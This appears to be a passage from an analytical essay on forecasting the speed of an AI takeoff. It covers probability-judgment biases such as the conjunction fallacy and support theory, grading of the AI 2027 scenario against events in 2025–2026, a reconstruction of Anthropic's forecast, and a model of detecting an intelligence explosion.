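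Another of their experiments is much closer to AI forecasting. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The average estimate was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very high answers. A second pair of questions, about American oil consumption, produced a smaller effect in the same direction.

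Each forecaster saw only one version, so none of them contradicted themselves. The LessWrong essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that this design also prevented anyone from taking the shorter question to mean a suspension without an invasion. But the mention of Poland may have reminded people of a plausible cause that the other group had overlooked. If so, they were right to give a higher number, and the other group's number was too low. This can't explain the Linda result, because those students saw both descriptions side by side.

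If *AI 2027* has reminded a reader of a real route to a fast takeoff, they should raise their probability of a fast takeoff as a whole, which must be at least as high as their probability of that route. If the story has only made a fast takeoff easier to picture, they should not change their forecast.

Stories seem to persuade largely through causal links. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a man picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought he was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When they asked another group about one man's heart attack and an unrelated man's age, the share making this error fell to 29%. They suggested that people naturally estimate how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher probability raises their estimate of both occurring together.

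A reader of *AI 2027* could easily do the same. After reading about 200,000 superhuman coders at work in March 2027, they might think superintelligence is 60% likely within a year, given those coders. If they had thought there was a 20% chance of the coders arriving so early, they should give the two events together a probability of $0.2 \times 0.6$, or 12%, rather than 60%.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that scenarios could usefully stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome was feasible, but that relying mainly on them to estimate probabilities could be highly misleading. One reason they gave is that a plan succeeds through one sequence of likely steps, which makes a good story, but can fail in many ways that are each unlikely. A fast takeoff is like the successful plan. A slow one could result from a shortage of computing power, a lack of training data, long retraining times or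 a government ban, and a story about any one of these may seem far-fetched even if at least one of them is quite likely to happen.

People are also bad at judging such combinations. Carlson and Yates (1989), in *Disjunction Errors in Qualitative Likelihood Judgment*, found that people very often rated "A or B" as less likely than one of the two by itself. Forecasters may therefore give too little probability to the row for takeoffs that last longer than three years or never finish, since it combines many different possibilities.

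### Scenarios that have to share 100%

The three rows of the starting distribution share 100%, but people who judge each possibility separately often give out more than that. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a 67-year-old heart attack patient to 52 expert doctors at Tel Aviv University. They asked each doctor for the probability of just one of four outcomes:

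| Outcome for the patient | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Dies in hospital | 14% |
| Leaves hospital but dies within a year | 26% |
| Lives for one to ten years | 55% |
| Lives for more than ten years | 69% |
| Total | 164% |

The doctors' task is a lot like forecasting takeoff, because the outcomes in both are ranges of time. The doctors also knew that colleagues were judging the other ranges. They presumably had experience with similar patients, whereas nobody has experience with a takeoff.

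The problem disappeared when there were only two possibilities. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 149 medical students about the same patient. Half estimated the chance that he would survive his hospital stay, and half estimated the chance that he would die during it. The averages were 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. So people don't simply overestimate whatever they are asked about.

Tversky and Koehler's *Support Theory* (1994) offers an explanation. They propose that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, and that the same event seems more probable when its description lists specific possibilities. In the theory, each description has a certain amount of support, $s$, and someone comparing $A$ with its alternative $B$ judges the probability of $A$ to be

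$$P(A) = \frac{s(A)}{s(A)+s(B)}$$

Dividing $B$ into $B_1$ and $B_2$ doesn't change what it covers, but the parts usually have more support between them than the whole:

$$s(B) \le s(B_1) + s(B_2)$$

Suppose a forecaster compares "under one year" with "anything else" and finds 3 units of support for each, so she says 50%. Then she divides "anything else" into takeoffs of one to three years, with 3 units of support, takeoffs that last longer for technical reasons, also with 3, and a halt to the research, with 1. A takeoff under one year now has 3 of the 10 units, so her forecast falls to 30%, although she has learned nothing new about AI. If she had instead divided the fast takeoffs by whether an American company, a Chinese company or a government project led them, her forecast would probably have risen. A reader who has studied five detailed fast scenarios and has only one vague idea of a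 slow one has unintentionally divided the fast takeoffs in a similar way.

Telling people that the total must be 100% doesn't solve this. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 59 junior doctors that instruction before asking them to diagnose a woman with abdominal pain. Some saw two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50%. Others saw a list with three more named diagnoses. Those three and "none of the above" covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list, but the doctors gave them a total of 69%. The average probability of gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

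Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found a similar effect in 1978 with car mechanics. They showed the mechanics a diagram of reasons a car might not start, with some common reasons missing. The mechanics raised the probability of "other problems" by only about half as much as they should have, and people who weren't mechanics did much worse.

These experiments show that people's answers depend on the description, but not that a longer description gives better answers. In the heart attack case, all four groups gave higher probabilities than the medical literature supported, so naming an outcome made the error worse. But in the diagnosis case, the longer list may have reminded doctors of illnesses they should have considered.

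Support theory doesn't fit all the evidence either. It implies that people's probabilities for two opposite possibilities will add up to 100%, as they did for the medical students. But when Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people how likely it was that alcohol freezes at a lower temperature than gasoline, and others how likely the reverse was, the averages added up to less than 100%. In *The Relation between Probability and Evidence Judgment*, Idson, Krantz and colleagues reported experiments with totals both above and below 100%. So when people know very little about a subject, as with takeoff, whether their total will be too high or too low is hard to predict.

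Detailed scenarios can distort the probabilities of open-minded experts more than those of other experts. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock divided experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas. He had experts work through detailed possible futures for countries such as Canada, and their probabilities then added up to well over 100%. The foxes were affected more than the hedgehogs, probably because they could find something plausible in almost every story.

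A forecaster whose probabilities add up to 164% could divide them all by 1.64. The results would be coherent but would still depend on how finely the forecaster had divided each part of the range of outcomes. Someone who gave five fast scenarios 15% each and one slow scenario 40% would end up with a 65% chance of a fast takeoff after rescaling, mainly because they had read more fast scenarios.

### When imagining a takeoff changes a forecast

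Imagining an event can make it seem more likely. A 1978 study by the psychologist John Carroll found that people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning the 1976 presidential election gave him a better chance than people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning. In a 1991 review of such experiments, Derek Koehler argued that imagining or explaining an outcome makes people temporarily treat it as true and interpret the evidence accordingly. That would explain why the effect can persist after they stop imagining it.

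Still, readers needn't ignore every change of mind that a scenario causes. Redelmeier and colleagues distinguish between an effect on memory and an effect on attention. The longer list of diagnoses could remind doctors of an illness they had forgotten. The heart attack question only drew the doctors' attention to the range of one to ten years, since they all knew already that a patient might live that long.

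Readers of *AI 2027* likewise already knew that a takeoff might last nine months. If a nine-month takeoff seems more likely to them only because they spent an hour reading about one, the change is probably an effect of attention, and they should undo it.

Undoing too much would also be a mistake, because experts often change their minds too little when they get real evidence. The book review *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* reports that foxes who were surprised by events moved their probabilities by about 59% of the amount that Bayes's rule required, and hedgehogs by about 19%. If the evidence should raise a forecast from 30% to 46%, a typical fox would stop at about 39% and a typical hedgehog at 33%. A reader who has learned to distrust vivid stories could also update too little when something relevant to takeoff actually happens.

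### Why medians don't add

In his interview with AXRP, Lifland put his median date for AC at about 2032 and his median for TED-AI, the milestone at which AI matches top experts in virtually everything, at about 2035. Most people would conclude that he expects the step between them to take three years. But his median for that step was about 1.25 years. He wasn't contradicting himself, because the difference between two medians needn't equal the median difference. Five equally likely (invented) futures show how this can happen:

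| Future | AC arrives | Years from AC to TED-AI | TED-AI arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2028 | 1 | 2029 |
| B | 2030 | 4 | 2034 |
| C | 2032 | 10 | 2042 |
| D | 2034 | 1 | 2035 |
| E | 2045 | 1 | 2046 |
| Median | 2032 | 1 | 2035 |

The medians are three years apart, but in three of the five futures the step from AC to TED-AI takes only one year. The long gaps in B and C push TED-AI past 2032 in futures where AC came fairly early, and there are no negative gaps to balance them. The average gap does equal the difference between the average dates, and both are 3.4 years here. But forecasters can't use averages if they assign some probability to "never".

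The result also depends on which gaps go with which AC dates. If the 4-year and 10-year gaps belonged to futures D and E, the median for TED-AI would be 2033, one year after the median for AC. In general, the median AC date plus the median gap equals the median TED-AI date if a later AC always means a gap at least as long. Lifland believes that late ACs and slow takeoffs tend to go together, but his medians imply that he thinks the connection is far from perfect.

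Subtracting medians would distort his takeoff forecast. His median for superintelligence was about 2036, four years after his median for AC, which would put a typical takeoff in the row for longer than three years. But his actual median for takeoff was two years, which is in the middle row. Inferring takeoff speed from published timelines therefore requires the forecaster's probabilities for the time between the two milestones.

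The same problem affects surveys. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers in one survey gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to adopt the machines. The 69-year gap doesn't mean the researchers expect adoption to take that long. Even with a single definition, reframing a question can move the answers by ten to fifteen years.

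Scott Alexander makes a related mistake in *My AI Opinions*. He defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and estimates how long after AGI two milestones will arrive. He gives a 25% chance that AI will be obviously smarter than top human geniuses in 90% of fields within one year, 50% within four and 75% within ten. He gives a 25% chance that AI will actually be doing half of knowledge work within three years, and 50% within ten. Because his median is four years for the first milestone and ten for the second, he concludes that the superhuman AI comes first in most futures.

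The medians alone don't show that superhuman AI will probably come before adoption. For example, there could be four equally likely futures in which superhuman AI takes half a year, 3, 9 and 30 years, while adoption takes 20, 2, 5 and 15 years respectively. These match every probability Alexander gives, but superhuman AI comes first in only one of the four. If the two gaps were independent, it would come first in roughly two-thirds of futures, depending on the exact shape of the distributions. Alexander also argues that a superintelligent AI could organise its own adoption, so adoption would often finish soon after superhuman AI arrived. So his conclusion is probably right, but it depends on how the two gaps are related.

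### Forecasts that depend on an "if"

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project clarified in August 2026 that their forecasts assume AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. Their supplementary materials had implied that they were allowing for slowdowns from other causes, such as government intervention. In practice they hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. Lifland published the figures of 30%, 30% and 40% before this clarification, so it is unclear whether he meant the 40% for long or unfinished takeoffs to include any in which a government halts the research.

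A reader who takes the figures as purely technical has to adjust them for a possible halt to forecast what will actually happen. In the earlier example, a 10% chance of a halt lowered the probability of a takeoff in under one year from 30% to 24%, because fast progress made a halt more likely.

The phrase "if nobody halts the research" can refer to two different probabilities. If a halt were impossible, 30% of takeoffs would last less than a year. If halts are possible but don't happen, the figure is $24/90$, or about 27%, because this excludes the takeoffs that people halted, including some of the fastest. The AI Futures Project forecasts the first probability. Someone looking back on a world without a halt would need the second, since the absence of a halt is slight evidence that progress wasn't frighteningly fast.

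In *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives a 15% chance that negotiations with China would produce a well-designed pause in AI development if the United States decided today that it wanted one. He explains that he is imagining the American government changing its mind by magic, rather than the kind of world where it really would, which might be full of frightening AI accidents. China might be much more willing to agree in such a world, so a forecaster can't simply multiply the 15% by the probability that the United States will want a pause.

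According to the review of Tetlock's book, the odds his experts gave also almost always rested on a less obvious unstated condition, that their interpretation of the world was right. Suppose a forecaster's model of takeoff gives a 50% chance of superintelligence within a year of AC. If she is 70% confident in the model and would say 10% if it were wrong, her forecast should be $0.7 \times 50 + 0.3 \times 10$, or 38%. If she reports 50%, she leaves out her doubts about the model.

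Conditional forecasts are still valuable, and better for some purposes. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how different investments or diplomatic strategies would change AI's progress, because an official who hears only that an event has a 20% chance can't tell whether any action would change that probability. The condition has to be explicit so that nobody compares a forecast that allows for government action with one that doesn't.

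### Asking for probabilities in a better order

A forecaster can avoid some of these errors by writing rival scenarios before assigning any probabilities. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at a similar level of detail, and the same advice applies to forecasting takeoff. Someone who has read a long story about a nine-month takeoff should write stories of similar length about a two-year takeoff and a ten-year one. They should then divide 100% among the three rows all at once, because judging the rows one at a time leads to totals like the doctors' 164%.

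This remedy can also make probabilities less consistent, because each extra story can make its row seem more likely. Tetlock's foxes gave less coherent probabilities as they considered more scenarios. Writing the same number of stories for each row reduces the problem, though it doesn't make the rows equally probable. Someone who thinks slow takeoffs are unlikely should be able to write a good story about one and still give slow takeoff a 10% probability.

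A remainder category, such as "none of the above", covers outcomes the forecaster has not imagined. But the doctors and mechanics gave such categories too little probability when important possibilities were missing from the list. Forecasters can check for this by estimating the remainder as a whole and then in parts. Suppose a forecaster gives 40% to "longer than three years, or never" but gets 55% after listing the reasons for delay. Neither number is automatically right. The forecaster has a reason to move towards 55% if the list included something they had forgotten, such as the time needed to retrain models. If they had already considered everything on it, the increase may come only from paying more attention to those reasons.

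Changing the form of the question can help too. When Tversky and Kahneman asked students which statement about Linda they would bet $10 on, the share choosing the longer one fell from 85% to 56%. People also tend to do better with frequencies than with probabilities. *Support Theory* reports that the excess over 100% was smaller when people estimated how often things happen. A forecaster could therefore imagine 100 possible futures, count how many have a takeoff of under one year, and then count how many of those also resemble *AI 2027*. Because the second count includes only futures from the first, it is hard to make it larger.

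Training may also help. According to *Better forecasting*, the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting study, gave its participants less than an hour of training a year. Some learned to develop scenarios, which included making sure that the probabilities of all the options added up to 100%, and others learned probabilistic reasoning. *Better forecasting* describes this training as a rare exception, since there is otherwise limited evidence that teaching people about their biases improves their decisions.

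The most thorough remedy is to estimate a joint distribution, which gives a probability to every combination of AC date and takeoff length. The estimates that Jeffrey's rule uses are enough to build one. The reader who gave a 40% chance to AC arriving before 2031 has this joint distribution:

| Time from AC to ASI | AC before 2031 | AC later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 year | 18% | 12% | 30% |
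| 1 to 3 years | 12% | 18% | 30% |
| Longer than 3 years, or never | 10% | 30% | 40% |
| Total | 40% | 60% | 100% |

The table also helps check other forecasts. If AC arrives before 2031 and takeoff lasts less than a year, superintelligence must arrive before 2032. So, assuming that AC arrives eventually, this reader has to give at least an 18% chance to superintelligence before 2032. If they had said 10%, one of their numbers would have to change. They also can't give superintelligence before 2032 a higher chance than AC before 2032, since AC has to come first.

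A simulation can fill in a more detailed table, with yearly dates, and the probabilities in it will be consistent with one another. They will still be wrong if the simulation's builders have misunderstood how AC and takeoff are related.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys a panel of AI experts, has used a simpler method. It described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030 and asked the experts to forecast which would best match reality. One scenario can be the best match even if none comes true exactly, so this method works with detailed scenarios and doesn't need a remainder category. But the boundaries between scenarios are vague. If AI in 2030 is brilliant at mathematics but can't run a laboratory, people may disagree about whether the moderate or the rapid scenario is closer. Adding a fourth scenario between those two would likely take probability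 from both.

The panel's answers also can't be used directly as a takeoff forecast, because they describe how far AI will have come by a certain date. Progress could be rapid until 2030 and then slow down after AC arrives, or it could be slow until 2045 and then lead to superintelligence within months. A reader who wants to use the three scenarios has to estimate the chance of a short takeoff after each one. Suppose they give the rapid, moderate and slow scenarios 25%, 50% and 25%, and think that a takeoff under one year has a 45% chance after rapid progress, 28% after moderate progress and 19% after slow progress. (All six figures are invented.) Their overall forecast is

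$$0.25 \times 45\% + 0.50 \times 28\% + 0.25 \times 19\% = 30\%$$

If they had treated "rapid" as another word for a short takeoff, they would have said 25%, which is close to their 30% forecast only because of the numbers in this example. If they raised the rapid scenario to 50% and lowered the moderate one to 25%, their forecast for a short takeoff would rise only to about 34%, while treating "rapid" and "short takeoff" as the same would give 50%.

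## Comparing a scenario with what happens

*AI 2027* begins in April 2025, so readers can already compare about a year and a half of it with real events. That period covers only the lead-up to the story's takeoff. The AI Futures Project made the comparison in February and August 2026 and used the results to estimate new dates for the takeoff.

### Measuring the pace

The project's method starts with a detailed, concrete story about how AI will develop. The forecasters later check whether events are roughly following the story. If they are, the forecasters estimate a pace multiplier, which is the speed of actual progress divided by the speed in the story, and speed up or slow down the rest of the forecast to match. If something that takes six months in the story takes eight months in reality, the multiplier is 0.75.

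The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) put the overall multiplier at about 65% in February. The individual measures varied a lot:

| Measure | In *AI 2027* | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's valuation | $500 billion in June 2025 | $500 billion in October 2025 |
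| Length of coding tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | Growth along a curve from the April 2025 model | 1.04 times as fast |
| Computing power | Rapid growth | Mostly on pace, except perhaps the largest training run |
| Speed-up of AI research from AI help (uplift) | Steady growth | 17% of the predicted pace |

Even a single measure can give different results depending on which forecast curve is used. The figure of 1.04 for task length compares METR's measurements with a typical run of the April 2025 model in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The graph the AI Futures Project originally published mistakenly showed a steeper curve, and comparing the same measurements with that curve gives a multiplier of 0.66.

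The overall figure also depends on how the project combines the measures. It averaged within each category and then across categories, which gave 58% to 66%, depending on the kind of average. When it counted each prediction separately, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the fifteen predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. To illustrate with invented scores, if the seven computing predictions averaged 95% and the other eight averaged 57%, the mean of all fifteen would be about 75%. If computing power were one of five categories and the other four each averaged 57%, the mean across categories would be about 65%.

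The AI Futures Project preferred the category average because its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, and other measures track capability more directly. That is a sensible reason, but someone who cares mainly about takeoff speed might give uplift much more weight than either method does.

In August the AI Futures Project raised its estimate to between 70% and 90%. Part of the increase reflected real developments. Lifland said in the comments on an article in the newsletter Second Thoughts that valuations had been growing at 44% of the predicted pace in February but had since roughly caught up, while revenue had moved further ahead. But the project had also changed its method by dropping some older predictions, including those about test scores in mid-2025, when SWE-bench scores had risen only 2.5 of the expected 13 points. Removing a low result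 raises the average even if AI is developing no faster, so the two gradings alone don't show that progress sped up.

The project also checked the parts of the story it couldn't score numerically. It judged that the section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had held up very well, but that the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", had not, since China doesn't appear to have merged its AI companies' projects into one. This error makes little difference to a takeoff forecast, because such a merger affects who is competing much more than how fast AI can improve itself.

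### Why the uplift score was so low

The Second Thoughts article argued that uplift was the most important part of the forecast, because the scenario depends on AI speeding up its own development. It therefore treated the 17% score for uplift as more significant than the 65% average. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that most of the shortfall came from a change in their estimate of where uplift had started.

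*AI 2027* came out before METR released its randomised trial of early-2025 coding tools, in which open-source developers took longer to finish tasks when they could use AI. The AI Futures Project has since concluded that its original estimate for early 2025 was too high. Its estimate for late 2025 is now about the same as its original estimate for early 2025.

For example, suppose forecasters estimate in January that AI makes research 10% faster, and predict that this uplift will reach 20% by December. They later learn that the true figures were 2% in January and 12% in December. Uplift rose by only 2 of the predicted 10 points from their original estimate, a score of 20%, but by all 10 from the corrected one, a score of 100%. Kokotajlo described the real case in much the same way, as a line with a similar slope that had shifted downwards.

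Both scores are informative. The lower level of uplift is a reason to expect the Automated Coder (AC) later, because uplift has further to go. But a forecaster who treats the 17% as a growth rate will expect uplift to keep growing slowly, which the evidence doesn't support. The overall 65% multiplier includes the 17% score, so applying 65% to future years partly treats a one-time correction as a lasting slowdown.

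### From a pace to a takeoff

The AI Futures Project treats the story's takeoff as filling 2027, starting with AC in January. That is 21 to 33 months after the beginning of April 2025. At 65% of the pace, the start and end come after

$$\frac{21}{0.65} \approx 32 \text{ months} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{33}{0.65} \approx 51 \text{ months}$$

so takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, AC would arrive in about August 2027 and superintelligence in about December 2028.

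Dividing by the multiplier changes the length of takeoff as well as its date. A twelve-month takeoff becomes about eighteen months at 65% and sixteen at 75%. The scenario's takeoff, which lasts nine months from the superhuman coder in March 2027, becomes about fourteen months at 65%. This moves it from the row for under one year to the row for one to three years. Nobody has observed any part of a takeoff, so this change comes entirely from assuming that the 2025 multiplier will still apply after AC.

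That assumption is doubtful because different things determine the pace in the two periods. Until AC, progress depends mostly on how quickly companies add computing power and on what their human researchers do with it. Afterwards, it depends much more on how well AI can improve AI. Slow chip deliveries could delay AC by a year without weakening this feedback loop. Takeoff would then start in late 2027 and still take twelve months. Or the loop could be much weaker than in the story, and a takeoff that started on the same date could last five years. The measured pace would be 65% in both cases.

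The two periods share some causes. If progress is slow because ideas are getting harder to find, both AC and the takeoff after it will probably take longer. A forecaster therefore needs some evidence of why the lead-up was slow before predicting a longer takeoff.

The AI Futures Project partly addressed this problem. It expects companies' computing power and human workforces to grow more slowly in the next few years, so a constant multiplier would be too optimistic. It adjusted its computer model so that takeoff happened at the dates implied by the 65% pace with no slowdown in computing power or hiring, then added the slowdown. This moved takeoff to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 and lengthened it from about eighteen months to two years. The model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, which would shorten takeoff.

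The forecasters didn't simply adopt this result. In February, Kokotajlo's median for the length of takeoff was about one year, half of what the corrected method gave. Lifland's was about two years, but he didn't expect AC until the early 2030s.

### Events that both sides expect

A gradual scenario could pass much of the same test, since both sides expect similar progress until AI nears top human ability. A commenter at Second Thoughts complained that *AI 2027* is really two stories, one in which things go on much as before until early 2027 and one in which AI suddenly takes over most office work. Predicting the first correctly doesn't imply that the second will happen.

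Such a match is only weak evidence about takeoff speed. Suppose a reader would have given the events of 2025 and 2026 a 50% chance if takeoff was going to last less than one year, 50% if one to three years, and 45% if it was going to take longer or never happen. (These chances are invented.) After seeing the events, the reader's forecast moves from the starting distribution of 30%, 30% and 40% to 31%, 31% and 38%.

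Suppose that AI research as a whole speeds up almost as much as coding, despite limited computing power. The same reader might have given this a 40% chance if takeoff were going to last under one year, 25% if it were going to last one to three years and 10% otherwise. This observation alone would change the original forecast to 51%, 32% and 17%. It is much stronger evidence than the close match, although the reader thought it less likely under all three outcomes.

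People disagree about how many such observations are possible before takeoff. The Second Thoughts article originally said that the explosive and gradual views "do not diverge" in their predictions until very advanced AI arrives. Lifland objected that this would mean nobody could get any evidence until then. He expected quite a lot of evidence, but thought people would need to interpret it carefully and might fail to update because none of it would be decisive. The article's author agreed that he had overstated the point and changed the sentence to say that the views don't diverge "much".

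### When the same result should move people differently

A benchmark score can be strong evidence for one forecaster and irrelevant to another. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, reviewed a survey in which 421 people had predicted AI's progress during 2025. Half of them expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Their median forecasts were almost exactly right for RE-Bench, which sets open-ended machine-learning problems (they predicted 1.1, against a best score of 1.13), and for the mathematics test FrontierMath (40%, against 40.7%). They were too high for SWE-bench Verified (88%, against 81%) and too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skill (62%, against 82%).

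People with short timelines, who expected such machines by 2030, did no better than those who expected them later. The second group did slightly better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Epoch AI points out that a person can have long timelines without expecting slow progress on benchmarks. They may think that high scores imply less about the ability to do real work. Lifland and Ege Erdil differ crucially on this point. Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it will take decades to reach human-level AI.

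A forecaster who believes that high scores lead quickly to automated research should move their AC forecast later when scores disappoint. Erdil has much less reason to change his mind, whatever the scores are. METR gives an example of how much such assumptions can matter in the AI Futures Model, where changing whether successive doublings in task length get easier could move AC from 2028 to 2049, even with the same measurements of what AI can do today.

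Epoch AI found the error in the revenue forecasts most striking. The median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025 was $16 billion, but the true figure was $30.4 billion. Revenue has continued to grow quickly. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August 2026. This growth suggests that businesses will find AI useful, but it is weaker evidence about takeoff, because customers can pay for a good coding assistant that is nowhere near able to run a research programme.

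### What Anthropic's forecast required

In March 2025 Anthropic sent the American government recommendations on AI policy, and wrote in a blog post about them that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. (The recommendations themselves said only that it could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027.) Anthropic meant AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work on its own for days or weeks. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, written in late 2025, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt worked backwards to find out what would have to happen first. Anthropic hadn't published such milestones, so these are his reconstruction of its view:

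| Date | What the forecast required |
|---|---|
| October 2025 | AI makes research engineers 1.3 times as fast |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times as fast; AI usually completes tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times; AI usually completes two-week tasks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times; AI usually completes tasks lasting many months |
| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering |
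| February 2027 | AI does virtually all AI research |
| March 2027 | Powerful AI |

Greenblatt compared Anthropic's forecast for powerful AI with *AI 2027*. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about where the scenario had it in June 2025, 27 months before the scenario reaches powerful AI. Anthropic's forecast left only 17 months, so AI would have had to develop about 1.6 times as fast as in the scenario from then on. Even the more favourable grading of August 2026 put the pace below 90% of the scenario's.

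Greenblatt gave powerful AI by early 2027 a chance of about 6%, and his median forecast was that engineers would be only 1.75 times as fast by the end of 2026. His forecast and Anthropic's differ so much within a year that their milestones can test them. He said in advance that if June 2026 matched the reconstruction, he would raise his 6% to about 15%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 2.8. Even after a perfect match, he would have thought Anthropic was probably wrong, because he expected later obstacles, including a possible gap of one to four years between automating engineering and powerful AI. He also thought that making engineers ten times as fast might make overall AI progress only about 70% faster.

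Greenblatt thought that if progress fell between the two forecasts, he should shorten his timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own. That seems to be roughly what happened, but the measurements are poor. According to the AI Futures Project's August update, Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026 that AI made their coding about four times as fast, which would put Anthropic ahead of the reconstruction. A METR study found a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, which would put it far behind, but METR thought this figure was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7 times for AI research work as a whole, which is already nearly the speed-up he had expected for engineers by December.

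The trend in Anthropic's surveys may be more reliable than the level. If employees always exaggerate by the same factor, the exaggeration has less effect on estimates of growth. They reported a speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times seven months later, so the part above 1 rose from 0.25 to 3, or more than three doublings. But the two figures aren't fully comparable, because the first was the median of a group selected for heavy use of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean from a different survey.

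### Indicators that could separate fast from gradual takeoffs

For forecasting takeoff speed, it is more useful to know whether faster coding leads to faster research than how much faster coding has become. In *AI 2027*, AI makes AI research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. Coding could speed up by much more than that while research barely speeds up, if researchers spend most of their time waiting for experiments.

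Companies have started to measure how much research work AI does. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 workdays for every day that a person worked. Researchers were also giving them more complex tasks. This shows that OpenAI uses agents heavily, but three days of running time may produce less than a day's worth of research. OpenAI noted that an increase in computing power may have affected its figures, and that people still had an important role in steering the work.

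The table below compares what a reader could expect to see before a fast takeoff and before a gradual one. The predictions are inferences from accounts of each kind of takeoff, and neither side has committed to them.

| Indicator | Before a fast takeoff | Before a gradual takeoff | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | Grows quickly | Also grows quickly for now | OpenAI: over $40 billion, triple the year before |
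| Speed-up of coding | Keeps doubling until AC | May double for years, or stall on the hardest tasks | Estimates from 1.04 to 4 times |
| Speed-up of all AI research | Follows coding closely | Falls far behind coding because experiments take time | About 1.7 times for research labour (Greenblatt) |
| Direction of research | AI increasingly chooses and interprets experiments | AI does more of the work while people direct it | 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, with people still steering |
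| Research taste | Improves on open-ended questions too | Improves mainly where a computer can check the answer | About equal to experts on checkable tasks |

The first row tells us almost nothing about which account is right, since both predict the same thing. The second is mainly about when AC will arrive. The last three are more informative, but their current values are compatible with either account. Greenblatt's 1.7, for example, measures the value of AI's help to the people doing research. The effect on progress is smaller, because progress also needs computing power. And P-Zero's finding about research taste covers only tasks with checkable answers, on which both accounts expect AI to do well.

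These indicators would be more useful if someone recorded them regularly and in the same way. A single reading of 1.7 can't show whether research is speeding up along with coding. If coding went from 2 to 8 times as fast over the next year, a rise in research from 1.7 to only 2 would be good evidence of a bottleneck, while a rise to 5 would be good evidence against one.

### Did 2026 bring evidence about takeoff?

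In the AI Futures Project's December 2025 update, Kokotajlo predicted that the next year would bring little evidence about takeoff speed. That prediction seems to have been largely right so far.

Much of the year's evidence was about the timeline. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median date for AC had already moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The most important quantity for takeoff, which economists call $r$, remained very uncertain. It measures how much extra research effort improves software relative to how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Once AI does all the research, software progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1. Li and colleagues cite an estimate from September 2026 with a 90% interval from 0.73 to 2.09, which allows either outcome.

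In 2026, the AI Futures Project added retraining time to its takeoff model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. This was one of the clearest changes to the model that year, and it came from thinking about the process rather than from a measurement.

P-Zero's tests of research taste are the main exception. Because of them, Lifland raised his estimate from 2.1 to 2.3 on the model's scale for how quickly AI's taste improves, which makes takeoff faster. Kokotajlo didn't change his estimate, because it was already 3. The tests gave some direct evidence about takeoff, but they changed only one forecaster's estimate, by about 10%, which is much less than the existing difference between the two.

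### How early anyone could detect an explosion

Better measurements might give more warning. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that governments urgently need to see more of what happens inside AI companies. Li and colleagues built on that paper's model to work out how soon an observer with nearly perfect information could tell that progress was accelerating.

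In their version, AI already does all AI research, and improvements ("ideas") arrive at random times. Each idea multiplies AI's capability by $1 + h$. Better AI finds ideas faster, so each idea also multiplies the rate at which further ideas arrive by $(1+h)^{0.39}$. An idea that doubles capability raises this rate by about 31%, and one that adds 1% raises it by about 0.4%. On average, the waits between ideas shrink fast enough that infinitely many ideas would arrive in a finite time. The "explosion" is the moment when that time runs out. AI would reach both superintelligence and physical limits before then.

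The observer sees exactly when each idea arrives and has to choose between two hypotheses, that ideas are arriving at a constant rate and that the rate is rising as described. They decide once, after a fixed number of ideas, and accept a 5% chance of error either way. The sizes of the ideas make a great difference:

| Improvement from each idea | Ideas needed | Average wait before deciding | Average time left |
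|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
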